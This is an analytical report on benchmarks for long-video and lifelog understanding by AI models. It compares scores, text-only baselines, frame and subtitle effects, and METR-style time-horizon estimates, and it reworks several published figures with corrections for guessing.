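*LVOmniBench* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,014 four-option questions, written by people, about 275 YouTube videos that last 10 to 90 minutes and average 34. The questions require both sound and picture, and about three quarters depend on speech, which a model that receives only frames cannot hear. In one of the hard questions, the model has to work out from the soundtrack which person is Toby before it can count things and recognise places in the video.

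To enforce the rule, the researchers gave a Gemini model each question with only the video, only the sound or only the text. Annotators then rewrote or deleted the questions the model could answer this way.

| Model | Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Sound and picture | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Sound and picture | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Picture only | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sound and picture | 42.9% |
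| Qwen3-VL-30B | Picture only | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Sound and picture | 35.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Sound and picture | 34.8% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | Sound and picture | 27.2% |

Sound raises Gemini 3 Flash's score by nearly 13 points. The open models seem to gain almost nothing from it, even when they can take in an hour of audio. The best open result comes from Qwen3-VL-30B, which received no sound, and Qwen3-Omni-30B, a related model that accepts sound, did no better. Its score of 35.8% is what a model would get if it knew one answer in seven and guessed the rest.

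The gap between Gemini and the open models also shrinks on harder questions. Tao and colleagues rated each question by how fine the details are, how much of the video it spans and how much reasoning it takes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.3% on the easiest group and 45.0% on the hardest, where the open models that received sound scored between 25% and 29%. These March 2026 results cover only whole models, not search systems. A pipeline with a good speech recogniser might do better, since most of the questions depend on what people say.

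### How close the scores are to the ceiling

The questions about long videos in Video-MME now leave little room for higher scores. DeLoVi scores 87.0%, so it gets 117 of the 900 questions wrong, and some of those may have disputed answers. Fu and colleagues list no human score among their main results, so the highest achievable score is uncertain, but it is probably below 100%. A difference of two or three points between top systems is close to what chance alone could produce.

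Models have more room to improve on LVBench. People answered 94.4% of its questions correctly and DeLoVi answered 78.2%, so DeLoVi made about four times as many mistakes. The gap between people and models depends on the kind of video. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 15 points behind people on recordings of events such as ceremonies and festivals (72.1% against 87.4%) and about 35 points behind on documentaries (54.3% against 89.8%).

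On 1h-walk, the best system scores more than 20 points below people, but eight more correct answers would raise its score above 90%. The test has too few questions to measure progress much beyond that.

Three human experts scored 85.0% on HourVideo. They answered 213 questions about 14 of the videos, so the figure is uncertain by about five points either way. People may do worse on HourVideo than on 1h-walk because some answers are debatable, as one might expect when a language model drafted the questions. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored nearly 48 points lower than the experts. Scores on LVBench and 1h-walk have risen a lot since then, so the gap on HourVideo is probably much smaller now.

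## How well do models handle days, weeks and months of footage?

In 2026 the search system DeLoVi correctly answered 78% of a set of multiple-choice questions about one person's week. It scored only 44% on a test whose questions draw on several days, and 47% on one where it had to write its own answers about recordings of up to 106 hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72% on a fourth test, which covers up to four months of a person's life. The people in that test filmed very little each day, so the higher score doesn't show that four months are easier to handle than several days.

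### One person's week

*EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded about eight hours of video a day from each of six people, who wore camera glasses for a week while they prepared an Earth Day celebration. Researchers usually test systems on the 500 EgoLifeQA questions about one participant. Each question comes at a set point in the week, and a system may use only what the glasses recorded before then.

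The footage before each question ranges from 12 minutes to 51.9 hours. The average is probably between 20 and 26 hours, because DeLoVi-S, which scores every caption, uses about half as many tokens on the average question as on questions with more than 40 hours of earlier footage.

On EgoLifeQA, GPT-5 scored 48.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.4% when given evenly spaced frames. GPT-5's score rose nearly 27 points, to 75.2%, when it received the captions that DeLoVi-S had picked. The gain was under ten points on the hour-long tests, so searching matters much more for a week of footage than for an hour. Replacing GPT-5 with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol added only 2.4 points, bringing the score to 77.6%, compared with eight or nine points on the hour-long tests. The remaining mistakes may therefore come mostly from the captions and the search.

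Most questions need very little of the footage. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna only the ten highest-ranked captions, which describe five minutes of video, it answered 66.6% of the questions correctly, six percentage points less than with a hundred captions.

The multiple-choice format also makes the search easier, because DeLoVi's scoring model receives the answer options with the question and can look for captions that mention one of them. Someone asking their smart glasses where they left a key would not supply four possible places.

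### Questions with evidence from several days

*EgoMemReason* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests like EgoLifeQA because a single moment, or a stretch of under ten minutes, usually contains the answer. For example, one EgoLifeQA question asks what was in the pot just before somebody set it aside. The paper's own test has 500 questions about the same week, covering all six people. A question needs evidence from 5.1 separate segments on average, and a viewer would have to go through 25.9 hours of video to find them all.

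The 25.9 hours measure how far back the evidence reaches, but the evidence itself is much shorter. If each segment is one of the 30-second clips the researchers built the questions from, five segments last two and a half minutes.

GPT-5 described the clips and GPT-5.2 drafted the questions. The researchers showed the questions to three models without the video and discarded any question that most of the models got right. Six people checked the remaining questions, spending about 20 minutes on each, and only 15% of the drafts remained. The number of answer options varies by question, and guessing gives 16.8% overall. The table shows the best score on each kind of question among the 17 systems in the original comparison.

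| What the question asks for | Guessing | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an object's place or condition changed, such as a bowl that moves from counter to sink to table | 19.6% | 46% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| How many different things of one kind have appeared so far | 16.7% | 50% | Molmo2-8B |
| The order of events from different days | 11.1% | 44% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Which earlier event fits a given place, activity or time | 17.3% | 44% | Gemini 3 Flash |
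| Where a person usually does something, such as using their phone | 19.3% | 50% | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| What a person usually does next, such as where they go after lunch | 19.2% | 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

No model does well on everything. Molmo2-8B, a small open model, got half of the counting questions right, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro got 26%. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score, 39.6%, when given 1,024 evenly spaced frames. A model could get the same score by answering 27% of the questions correctly and guessing the rest.

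DeLoVi-S with GPT-6.1 Sol later scored 44.4%, which corresponds to knowing about a third of the answers. Its search helps less here than on EgoLifeQA. Switching from evenly spaced frames to captions from DeLoVi-S raised GPT-5's score from 27.8% to 37.2%, a gain of 9 points compared with 27 on EgoLifeQA. Ranking captions works best when one of them contains the answer, but no single caption records where a person usually uses their phone. SiLVR, which gives the model the captions of the entire recording, scored 39.6% on this test against 36.4% for DeLoVi-S when both used GPT-6 Luna. On EgoLifeQA, SiLVR did worse, with 65.2% against 72.6%.

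Models can find the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. Wang and colleagues examined Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes in a sample of 100 questions. In 32% of the mistakes, the model missed important visual information, and in 28% it misread a detail. In another 32% it had the right details but reasoned incorrectly from them, and in the remaining 8% it reasoned correctly but still gave a wrong answer.

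The main results include no human score, so it is hard to know how much of the gap to 100% comes from unclear questions. The people who checked the questions saw the relevant clips next to each one, which is much easier than remembering a week of footage. The filtering also puts GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B at a slight disadvantage, because correct guesses by these three models were used to remove questions from the test.

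### Written answers about a game, a week and a livestream

MM-Lifelong, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Multimodal Lifelong Understanding*, has 181.1 hours of footage in three parts:

- **Day:** a complete run through a role-playing game, lasting 23.6 hours.
- **Week:** 51.9 hours from the glasses of one EgoLife participant.
- **Month:** 105.6 hours of livestreams by one man, who travels through several countries over 51 days.

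People wrote the questions and marked the passages that contain the evidence. One question is when a male fan had last kissed the streamer on the cheek before it happened in Mongolia, and the answer is on a street in Chengdu. Another question is how many times the streamer heard a certain song while browsing videos, and the answer is eight.

The systems write their own answers, without options to choose from. GPT-5 compares each answer with the correct one and rates it from 0 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct and a 3 as half correct. Chen and colleagues also graded the answers of three systems by hand, and GPT-5's grades agreed almost perfectly with theirs.

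The table compares the three tests. The MM-Lifelong figures for people and for GPT-5 with evenly spaced frames are averages over the test's 1,023 evaluation questions, calculated from the separate scores for its three parts.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-5, evenly spaced frames | DeLoVi-S with GPT-5 | DeLoVi-S with GPT-6.1 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoLifeQA | 25% | 48.6% | 75.2% | 77.6% | – |
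| EgoMemReason | 16.8% | 27.8% | 37.2% | 44.4% | – |
| MM-Lifelong | near 0% | 15.0% | 37.1% | 46.8% | 87.0% |

The 46.8% score on MM-Lifelong shows more knowledge than the similar 44.4% on EgoMemReason, because guessing adds almost nothing to MM-Lifelong scores. The MM-Lifelong score is still 40 points below the human score, while the gap on LVBench is 16 points.

MM-Lifelong reports that 127 of its questions have a "temporal certificate" of more than ten hours, citing EgoSchema for the term. In EgoSchema, a certificate is the total length of the necessary passages. MM-Lifelong must be using the term differently, since those 127 questions alone would need over 1,270 hours of evidence, and all the marked passages together last about 182 hours. It presumably means the time from the first piece of evidence to the last. One of the 127 questions asks for every occasion on which the streamer sang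 a particular song on a subway, in several cities. Across the whole dataset, the evidence averages about eight and a half minutes per question, and more than half of the marked passages are shorter than 90 seconds.

### Too many frames, or too few?

Chen and colleagues name two ways in which systems fail on MM-Lifelong. One is the "working memory bottleneck", which affects models that receive frames from the whole recording at once. The researchers argue that extra frames help at first, but once the context is saturated, further frames add more noise than evidence and accuracy drops.

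Their results support this only weakly. They tested three open models at two frame counts. On the livestream, Eagle-2.5 fell from 6.1% with 32 frames to 4.4% with 512, and the other two lost less than half a percentage point. On the week of glasses footage, two of the three did better with more frames, including Eagle-2.5, which rose from 7.0% to 9.5%.

A simpler explanation for the low scores is that the frames rarely show the evidence. Over 105.6 hours, 512 frames are about 12 minutes apart. GPT-5 received 50 frames, or about one every two hours. A test for saturation would have to keep the frames that show the evidence and vary the number of other frames.

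The other failure, "global localization collapse", occurs when a system searches for the relevant passage and fails to find it. VideoMind and LongVT both try to locate the passage directly in the full recording. To measure how well they do, Chen and colleagues split the recording into five-minute blocks. The score is the number of blocks that both the system and the annotators picked, divided by the number that either picked. On the livestream, VideoMind scored 0.3% and LongVT 0.1%, while people scored 33.5%. Both systems answered about 8% of the questions correctly, roughly half as many as GPT-5 did with its 50 frames.

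Chen and colleagues blame the sparse, month-long timeline, but the days between broadcasts add no footage to search. The same two systems also scored only about 1% on the game, which has no gaps. A day of continuous video already seems too much for this method.

Chen and colleagues' own system, ReMA, first summarises every five minutes of video in text. GPT-5 then searches the summaries and calls up passages of the video to check them. Asked how the streamer got around Chongqing one evening, ReMA ruled out a boat in Hong Kong and a flying car on display in daylight, and correctly answered a car and a ship. It scored 15.5% on finding the evidence in the livestream and answered 18.6% of the questions correctly.

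Even when ReMA finds the right stretch of video, it can misread what is there. One question asks for the order of four exercises near the Shaolin temple, including a frog jump. ReMA inspected the correct stretch several times but found no frog jump in most of those inspections.

Summarising shorter segments seems to help. On an early version of the day part, ReMA scored 3.7% when it summarised the whole video at once, 9.4% with five-minute segments and 12.8% with two-minute ones. DeLoVi-S uses 30-second clips, and with GPT-5 it scored 37.1% on the whole test, about twice ReMA's score with the same model. DeLoVi-S's captions came from a newer model, though, so clip length may explain only part of the difference.

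### How much footage is in a month?

The streamer went live 23 times in 51 days, and his longest break lasted over nine days. His 105.6 hours of video are still a lot to search, even though they cover less than 9% of that period.

*EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer span with much less footage. It contains 301 hours of video from 20 people, who filmed parts of their daily lives with phones and action cameras over 20 to 120 days. The consent form suggested filming about half an hour a day. After the researchers removed poor recordings, 738 clips remained, averaging 24.5 minutes each. The clips amount to less than 14 minutes of video per person per calendar day.

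| Person | Calendar span | Footage |
|---|---|---|
| EgoMonth, participant 1 | 120 days | 25.9 hours |
| EgoMonth, participant 12 | 120 days | 15.3 hours |
| EgoMonth, participant 13 | 120 days | 30.4 hours |
| EgoMonth, participant 17 (most footage) | 90 days | 45.5 hours |
| EgoMonth, participant 18 (least footage) | 20 days | 1.7 hours |
| EgoMonth, average of all 20 | 67 days | 15.1 hours |
| EgoLifeQA, one participant | 7 days | 51.9 hours |

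Nobody in EgoMonth recorded as much in three or four months as the EgoLifeQA participant did in a week.

The test has 1,443 human-written, four-option questions in 14 categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 71.8% across the categories, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, averaged 58.0%. Three people who had not written the questions averaged 94.2%, with unlimited time and the option to rewatch anything.

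Gemini did well on habits (84.8%) and on where objects are relative to one another (86.3%). It was much weaker on when something happened (60.7%), which way the wearer was facing (58.3%) and how often an event occurred (52.0%). Habits may be easy because they show up in almost any selection of frames. VITA-1.5, a small open model, scored 78.3% on habits with only 16 frames. To count events, a model has to find every occurrence and recognise when two clips show the same one.

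Many questions do not require months of memory. Under the guidelines, annotators should favor questions that connect distant recordings, but they may ask about a single clip in categories such as visual details, the wearer's location and the time of an event. Those three categories contain 489 questions, a third of the test.

It is also unclear how much footage the models received. Chen and colleagues give the number of frames for each open model, between 16 and 512, and say that Gemini received one frame per second. But they do not report, even in the appendices, whether a question came with one clip, several clips or everything the person had recorded.

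Gemini is very unlikely to have received all of a participant's footage. At one frame per second, the average participant's 15.1 hours come to about 54,000 frames. To fit in a context window of one million tokens, each frame could use only 18 tokens, compared with about 270 in the EgoLife test. A clip of average length needs about 400,000 tokens at the normal rate, so it fits. The researchers therefore probably gave Gemini only the clips that a question was about, in which case they had already done most of the work of finding the relevant footage.

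Gemini's score on EgoLifeQA fits this explanation. The same model scored 46.4% there, also with four options, when its frames were spread over everything the participant had recorded up to that point. Its EgoMonth score was 25 points higher, but questions about months of someone's life are unlikely to be that much easier than questions about a week. The higher score makes more sense if the model was usually watching one or two clips of about 25 minutes each.

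## How much of a good score comes from watching the video?

Models can answer many questions about a video without receiving any of it. Researchers measure this with a text-only run, or blind baseline, in which the model gets the question and the answer options but no frames, sound or subtitles. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran seven commercial models this way on Video-MME, where random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 47.0%, GPT-5 48.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%.

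Text alone is reportedly enough to answer 40–60% of the questions in popular benchmarks, but this figure includes lucky guesses. A model could score 58.2% by knowing 44% of the answers and guessing the rest, or 48.2% by knowing 31%. Those shares are still a large part of the test. Video-MME tried to exclude questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Newer models know more and are better at ruling out options, so they can answer some of the questions that passed this filter.

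### Knowledge and clues in the wording

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues found several kinds of shortcut for answering questions without watching the video. If a question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, the wording suggests that it becomes more colourful. General knowledge is enough to answer that a person descending a cliff relies on a rope. If a question asks where someone pours cooking oil, and the options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok, a model can rule out the first three. It can also guess correctly from what cats usually do that the cat in a video is grooming itself.

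*DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) shows that a model needs the video more for some types of question than for others. Without seeing any frames, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered every question about what a caregiver should do in principle, but it scored 50%, the same as guessing between two options, on whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately.

Models can sometimes find the right answer from the options alone. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using about 300 questions from most of them. On ExAct, a test about sports and other physical skills, Claude Opus 5 picked the correct option out of five on 240 of 300 questions without seeing the question or the video. In one case, the four wrong options gave advice to "the player" and explained why, while the correct one said "the participant" and gave no reason.

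Asking for written answers removes the clues that multiple-choice options give. On *Moment-Video* (2026), six models without the video answered only 1.3% to 11.0% of the open-ended questions correctly, and they did better on the multiple-choice ones. The long-video test VideoEval-Pro uses short written answers to avoid such clues. Both VideoEval-Pro and *VirtueBench* (2026) argue that guessing inflates scores on most long-video benchmarks.

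Models given only the text can also score near chance on good multiple-choice questions. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a memory test with footage from wearable cameras, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% from text alone, slightly below the chance level of 25%. On *SIV-Bench* (2025), which covers social interaction, five models scored close to the 20% chance level. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, and the history of Video-MME suggests larger ones may eventually find clues it missed.

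### Single frames

Wu and colleagues designed LongVideoBench to fix what they called single-frame bias, where models scored hardly any better on earlier tests when they received more frames. On EgoSchema, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained only 2.5 points when it received 150 frames instead of 16. LongVideoBench questions first describe a moment, such as the woman with the backpack coming down the hill, which the model has to find before it can answer. In their tests, GPT-4o rose from 41.7% with one frame to 66.7% with 256.

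The audit by Song and colleagues provides a later check. The table also includes *HLV-1K* (2025), a test of models on hour-long videos, and Video-MME-v2, the successor to Video-MME. None of the models received sound or subtitles.

| Test | Guessing | Text only | One frame | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 70.2% / 80.0% |
| LongVideoBench | 21% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 60.4% / 76.3% |
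| MLVU | 25% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 64.6% / 74.7% |
| LVBench | 25% | 37.3% | 38.3% | 45.6% / 58.7% |
| HLV-1K | 25% | 67.0% | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| HourVideo | 20% | 22.7% | 20.3% | 21.2% / 24.0% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 13% | 29.3% | 28.0% | 36.4% / 48.0% |

For most tests, Song and colleagues give two scores with 32 frames but do not say which model got which score. Each score is also uncertain by five or six points because the samples are small, so only the larger differences mean much.

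The results partly support the design of LongVideoBench. One frame adds little to what a model can work out from the text, and 32 frames usually add more. But the design did not prevent models from guessing from the text alone. A 2026 model that sees no frames scores 52.7%, 11 points more than GPT-4o scored with one frame in 2024. The questions' descriptions of moments in the video may even help such a model, since they bring the average question to 44 words.

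On HLV-1K, adding 32 frames raises the text-only score by only about two points. HourVideo's builders removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer without the video, and even newer models gain almost nothing from the text alone. But adding 32 frames barely helps them either, probably because the frames are nearly a minute and a half apart in a video of average length. HourVideo therefore reveals little about models that receive too few frames.

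Song and colleagues also compared the same model's answers to each question with and without frames. Of 289 questions from Video-MME, the model got 85 right only with the frames and 31 right only without them. Many of those 31 were probably lucky guesses, but frames can also make a model miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

### Frames in the wrong order

If a model follows events, it should do worse when the frames arrive in random order. Song and colleagues shuffled 32 frames per video on 51 benchmarks that had passed the earlier checks. On the median benchmark, the model still got 96% of the score it got with the frames in order. When it saw only one continuous tenth of the video, it got 78% of that score on the median benchmark.

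These percentages include answers that don't require the video, so they understate the importance of order and coverage. Suppose a model scores 57% from text alone and 70% with ordered frames. If it keeps 96% of the 70% after the frames are shuffled, it scores 67%, so shuffling has removed about a fifth of the 13 points that the frames added. Keeping 78% would leave it at 55%, no better than with no video.

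Many questions, such as one about the colour of a jacket, do not depend on order, so the result matters more for benchmarks whose papers claim to test reasoning about time. On six of 15 such benchmarks, scores stayed above 90% of their original level after shuffling. Seven of the 15 had passed all the earlier checks, and on six of those seven, scores fell by at least a quarter. Tests of order can therefore work, but their builders have to remove the other shortcuts first.

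### Subtitles

Wu and colleagues tested frames and subtitles separately on LongVideoBench:

| Input | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles only | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Frames only | 60.6% | 62.9% |
| Both | 66.7% | 63.9% |

GPT-4o and Gemini both scored well above chance with subtitles alone. Adding subtitles to the frames raised GPT-4o's score by only six points and Gemini's by one, so subtitles and frames evidently provide some of the same information. The same Gemini model gained ten points from full subtitles on Video-MME, so how much subtitles help depends on the test.

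### Videos seen in training

A model may also recognise a film from its training data and recall the plot. A text-only run would miss this, because the model might need to see a frame to recognise the film.

The available evidence is indirect. Song and colleagues searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, for exact copies of benchmark questions. They found 14% of the questions they sampled from Video-MME and 17% of those they sampled from LVBench. A match shows that the wording of a question is public, but not that a model was trained on the answer.

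The oldest benchmarks don't have the highest text-only scores relative to guessing. They probably would if leaked answers were the main reason for high text-only scores, because they have been online longest. The median benchmark from 2023 has a text-only score 14 points above guessing, compared with 8 points for 2024, 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that text-only scores on the newer tests are high for another reason, which is that language models helped write the questions and may have left clues in them.

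### Video-MME-v2

*Video-MME-v2* (April 2026), from the Video-MME team led by Chaoyou Fu, is designed to block most of these shortcuts. It has 800 videos and 3,200 questions, in linked groups of four. Almost every question has eight options, so guessing scores about 12.5%. At least one wrong option fits part of the evidence but contradicts a detail.

Video-MME-v2 excludes questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from text alone. To avoid videos that models had seen in training, it uses mostly recent ones, over 80% from 2025 or later, and leaves out classic films and the best-known work of leading influencers. Twelve annotators and 50 reviewers spent more than 3,300 hours on it. Its questions are harder to answer without the video than those in its predecessor, Video-MME. The text-only scores in the audit correspond to knowing about 19% of the answers on Video-MME-v2, compared with 42% on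 Video-MME.

The groups are meant to show whether a model understands a video or just got a few isolated answers right. The two kinds of group have different scoring rules.

**Consistency groups** test one ability with four different questions. For a fitness video, one question might ask for the order of the exercises and another for the order of the movements within one exercise. A model that answers N of the four correctly scores (N/4)², so one correct answer earns 6% of the credit, two earn 25%, three earn 56% and four earn 100%.

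The questions in a **coherence group** follow a line of reasoning. If a character fakes his own death, for example, the questions first cover the signs that he has died, then the details that do not fit, then his purpose and the conclusion. A model gets credit only for correct answers before its first mistake.

One group is about a shell game, in which a host hides a ball and rearranges the shells twice. The questions are:

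1. Is there a ball under any of the shells?
2. Which shell is it under at the end?
3. Which shell was it under after the first rearrangement?
4. Which shell was it under at the start?

Suppose a model gets only the third of four questions wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 75%. If the questions form a consistency group, the score is (3/4)², or 56%. If they form a coherence group, only the first two answers count, so the score is 50%, or 25% if this share is also squared, which the paper does not specify. If the model had missed the first question instead, the consistency score would still be 56%, but the coherence score would be zero.

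The coherence rule would be too strict here because the last three questions go backwards in time, and a model can identify where the ball started even if it can't identify where it went next.

| Who answered | Input | Per question | By group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Picture and sound | 94.9% | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Picture and sound | 66.1% | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Picture only | 56.8% | 38.2 |
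| Qwen3.5-397B | 512 frames and subtitles | 55.9% | 39.1 |
| GPT-5 | 50 frames and subtitles | 55.6% | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 frames | 44.7% | 26.4 |

The videos average about ten minutes, and 99% last less than 20. Gemini 3 Pro's per-question score is still 29 points below that of people, so models have a lot of trouble even with videos far shorter than an hour.

The paper takes the drop from 66.1 to 49.4 as evidence that even the best models are inconsistent. However, most of that drop follows from the scoring rule. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its correct answers fall at random across the groups, its expected score on consistency groups is:

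p² + p(1 − p)/4

For p = 0.661, the formula gives 49%, and Gemini scored 50.8 on those groups. For people, it gives 91%, and they scored 91.7. The comparison is approximate because both values of p are averages over all the groups. On these figures, Gemini seems about as consistent as would be expected from its accuracy. Its correct answers do not cluster much in particular groups, so a right answer to one question is little evidence of whether it can answer the other three.

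### When step-by-step reasoning helps

Several models on Video-MME-v2 have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason step by step before answering. The table shows how many points this mode added to or subtracted from their group scores.

| Model | With subtitles | Without subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | +4.3 | +5.7 |
| KimiVL-16B | −3.3 | −3.3 |

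Thinking usually helps more when the model has subtitles, and without them it sometimes lowers the score. *Video-MME-v2* suggests that text gives models a firmer basis for reasoning, and that they rely too much on language. The evidence for harm is weaker, because a loss of 0.6 points could easily be chance and KimiVL-16B lost just as much with subtitles as without.

### Is it wrong to use speech and knowledge?

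People also use speech and general knowledge to understand videos. They follow a film largely through its dialogue, and they know what usually happens in a restaurant or at an airport. Wu and colleagues include subtitles in LongVideoBench partly for this reason, and the people who took the Video-MME-v2 test could hear the sound. A model that answers a question about a lecture from the speaker's words has understood part of the video, but its score shouldn't count as evidence that it can follow the pictures.

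General knowledge is a problem only when it replaces evidence from the video. A correct answer given before the video starts doesn't show any understanding of it. One way to check whether a model is using the video is to show it one that contradicts what people expect. In one question from the audit, a clip of a butterfly emerging runs backwards, so the butterfly appears to return to its chrysalis. Nine open models and Claude Opus 5, all working from a fixed set of frames, chose the normal direction. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly when it could use software tools to inspect the video, as did two other agents.

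In one test, both leading models clearly got much of their score from the video, not just from shortcuts. Song and colleagues collected 840 hard questions that had survived their checks. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with a fixed set of frames and 21.3% without the video. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with tools, scored 79.3% with the video and 18.7% without it. Human volunteers scored 55.0%, and the best open model scored 19.0%. The selection put the open models at a disadvantage, because it removed questions that two small Qwen models could answer. It may also have favoured Claude Opus 5, which checked the answers.

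The audits cast doubt on comparisons between generations of models. The text-only score on Video-MME rose by 11 points from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. When GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-5 in the search system DeLoVi, the score on the long videos rose by 9.2 points. Better guessing could explain some of that gain, and testing both models on the text alone would show how much.

Comparisons are more reliable when the same model answers the same questions with different evidence. GPT-5 scored nearly 27 points higher on EgoLifeQA with DeLoVi's captions than with evenly spaced frames. Its general knowledge and the answer options were the same both times, so they cannot account for the gain.

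A model that can answer a question correctly from text alone may still use the video when it has one. On Video-MME, adding 32 frames raised the score by 14 to 23 points over text alone. The model may also have used the frames to confirm answers it could have guessed, so this gain is a minimum estimate of how much it relied on the video.

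## Does a longer video make a question harder?

Models usually score lower on longer videos, but the drop is small relative to the difference in length. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes, 74.3% for videos of 4 to 15 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The long videos are on average about 30 times as long as the short ones, but the share of wrong answers less than doubled. METR concluded from results like these that a time horizon may not suit video understanding. Accuracy falls more in tests that hide a short clip in increasing amounts of unrelated footage.

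### The slope on Video-MME

For its July 2025 comparison of domains, METR mostly used scores published by others. The Video-MME leaderboard gives each model one score each for short, medium and long videos without subtitles. METR used each video's length as the time a person would need to answer, but noted that people with a video player can probably answer much faster.

Three scores are enough to estimate both a model's horizon h and its slope β, which measures how much the odds of success fall each time the length doubles. METR set the guessing rate at 25% and chose the values of h and β that made the observed scores most probable. One overall score isn't enough to estimate both, so for benchmarks that publish only one per model, METR assumed the average slope on its software tasks, about 0.6.

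METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. This threshold is a judgement about when a horizon stops being meaningful, and another researcher might set it somewhat higher or lower.

Video-MME would fail even a somewhat more lenient rule. Fu and colleagues tested 13 models when they introduced the benchmark. When the scores are corrected for guessing, the line from the short videos to the long ones has a slope, β, below 0.25 for 11 of the 13 models. The slope is 0.17 for GPT-4o, 0.18 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.19 for GPT-4V. The two exceptions are small open models that scored 31% and 33% on the long videos, which is so close to chance that a difference of a point or two changes β considerably.

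METR also found that the slope on Video-MME gets shallower as models improve, because the best models do not do much worse on long videos than on short ones. On METR's software tasks, the slope is about the same for weak and strong models. The leaderboard had no leading models newer than Gemini 1.5, so the analysis does not cover current models, whose slopes may well be shallower still. In a later note on the limits of time horizon, METR (2026) repeated that the measure does not apply to every set of tasks.

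### Two hours or seventeen?

METR mentions in passing that Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate would drop below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The figure is easy to reproduce from the scores for short and long videos and their average lengths, 80.7 seconds and 41.1 minutes. If L stands for the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), the logistic formula gives:

β = (L_short − L_long) / log₂(t_long / t_short)

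log₂ h = log₂ t_long + L_long / β

The first line calculates the slope between the two groups. The second uses that slope to extrapolate from the long videos to the length at which the success rate would be 50%.

| Step | Raw scores | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Success on short videos | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| Success on long videos | 67.4% | 56.5% |
| Log-odds, short videos | 1.50 | 1.13 |
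| Log-odds, long videos | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Doublings from short to long | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| β | 0.156 | 0.176 |
| Further doublings to even odds | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Length at even odds | about 1,040 minutes | about 116 minutes |

The correction subtracts the 25% that guessing would score and divides by the remaining 75%. This reduces the answer from 17 hours to 116 minutes. On the corrected curve, the raw score would still be 62.5% at that length and would fall to 50% only at about 30 hours.

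The line fits the medium videos well. The raw calculation predicts 74.6%, and Gemini scored 74.3%. But the fit only covers videos up to an hour long, and the 17-hour figure assumes that the same line holds for videos 25 times as long as the average long video.

Even if it does, the shallow slope makes the result unstable. The second equation divides the log-odds by β, which is 0.176, so any error in the log-odds becomes nearly six times as large. The result is in doublings, so adding one to it doubles the horizon. An error in the score on long videos also distorts β. With 900 questions in each group, that score has a margin of error of about three points.

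| Scores used | Even odds, raw | Even odds, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 17 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Long-video score 3 points lower | 6.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Long-video score 3 points higher | 76 hours | 5.5 hours |
| With subtitles (84.5% short, 77.4% long) | 5,900 hours | 206 hours |

With a β of 0.6, a three-point error in the long-video score would move the corrected horizon by only about a fifth, if β stayed the same. Here the same error can move it by a factor of almost three. Subtitles have an even larger effect. They raised Gemini's score by ten points on long videos but only three on short ones, which flattened the line and moved the corrected horizon from about two hours to more than eight days. The subtitles clearly helped, but they can't have made the model a hundred times better at handling length.

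### What else changes as videos get longer

Even the shallow slope on Video-MME may overstate the effect of length. Fu and colleagues give three reasons why models did worse on the long videos: these videos had more reasoning questions, many models saw frames that were further apart, and long inputs are themselves hard for models to process. Only the last two are effects of length, and the spacing between frames also depends on how many frames the researchers supply.

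Wider gaps between frames probably matter little for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It received one frame per second for short and medium videos and one every two seconds for long ones. The corrected slope is 0.18 from short to medium, where the frame rate stayed the same, and 0.17 from medium to long, where the frame rate halved.

Video-MME's questions are a bigger problem, because those about longer videos also require more evidence. The median certificate, the footage needed to confirm an answer, is 26 seconds for short videos and 891 seconds for long ones, a 34-fold increase that slightly exceeds the increase in video length. Video-MME results therefore can't show whether models struggle because the video is longer or because the question requires more of the footage.

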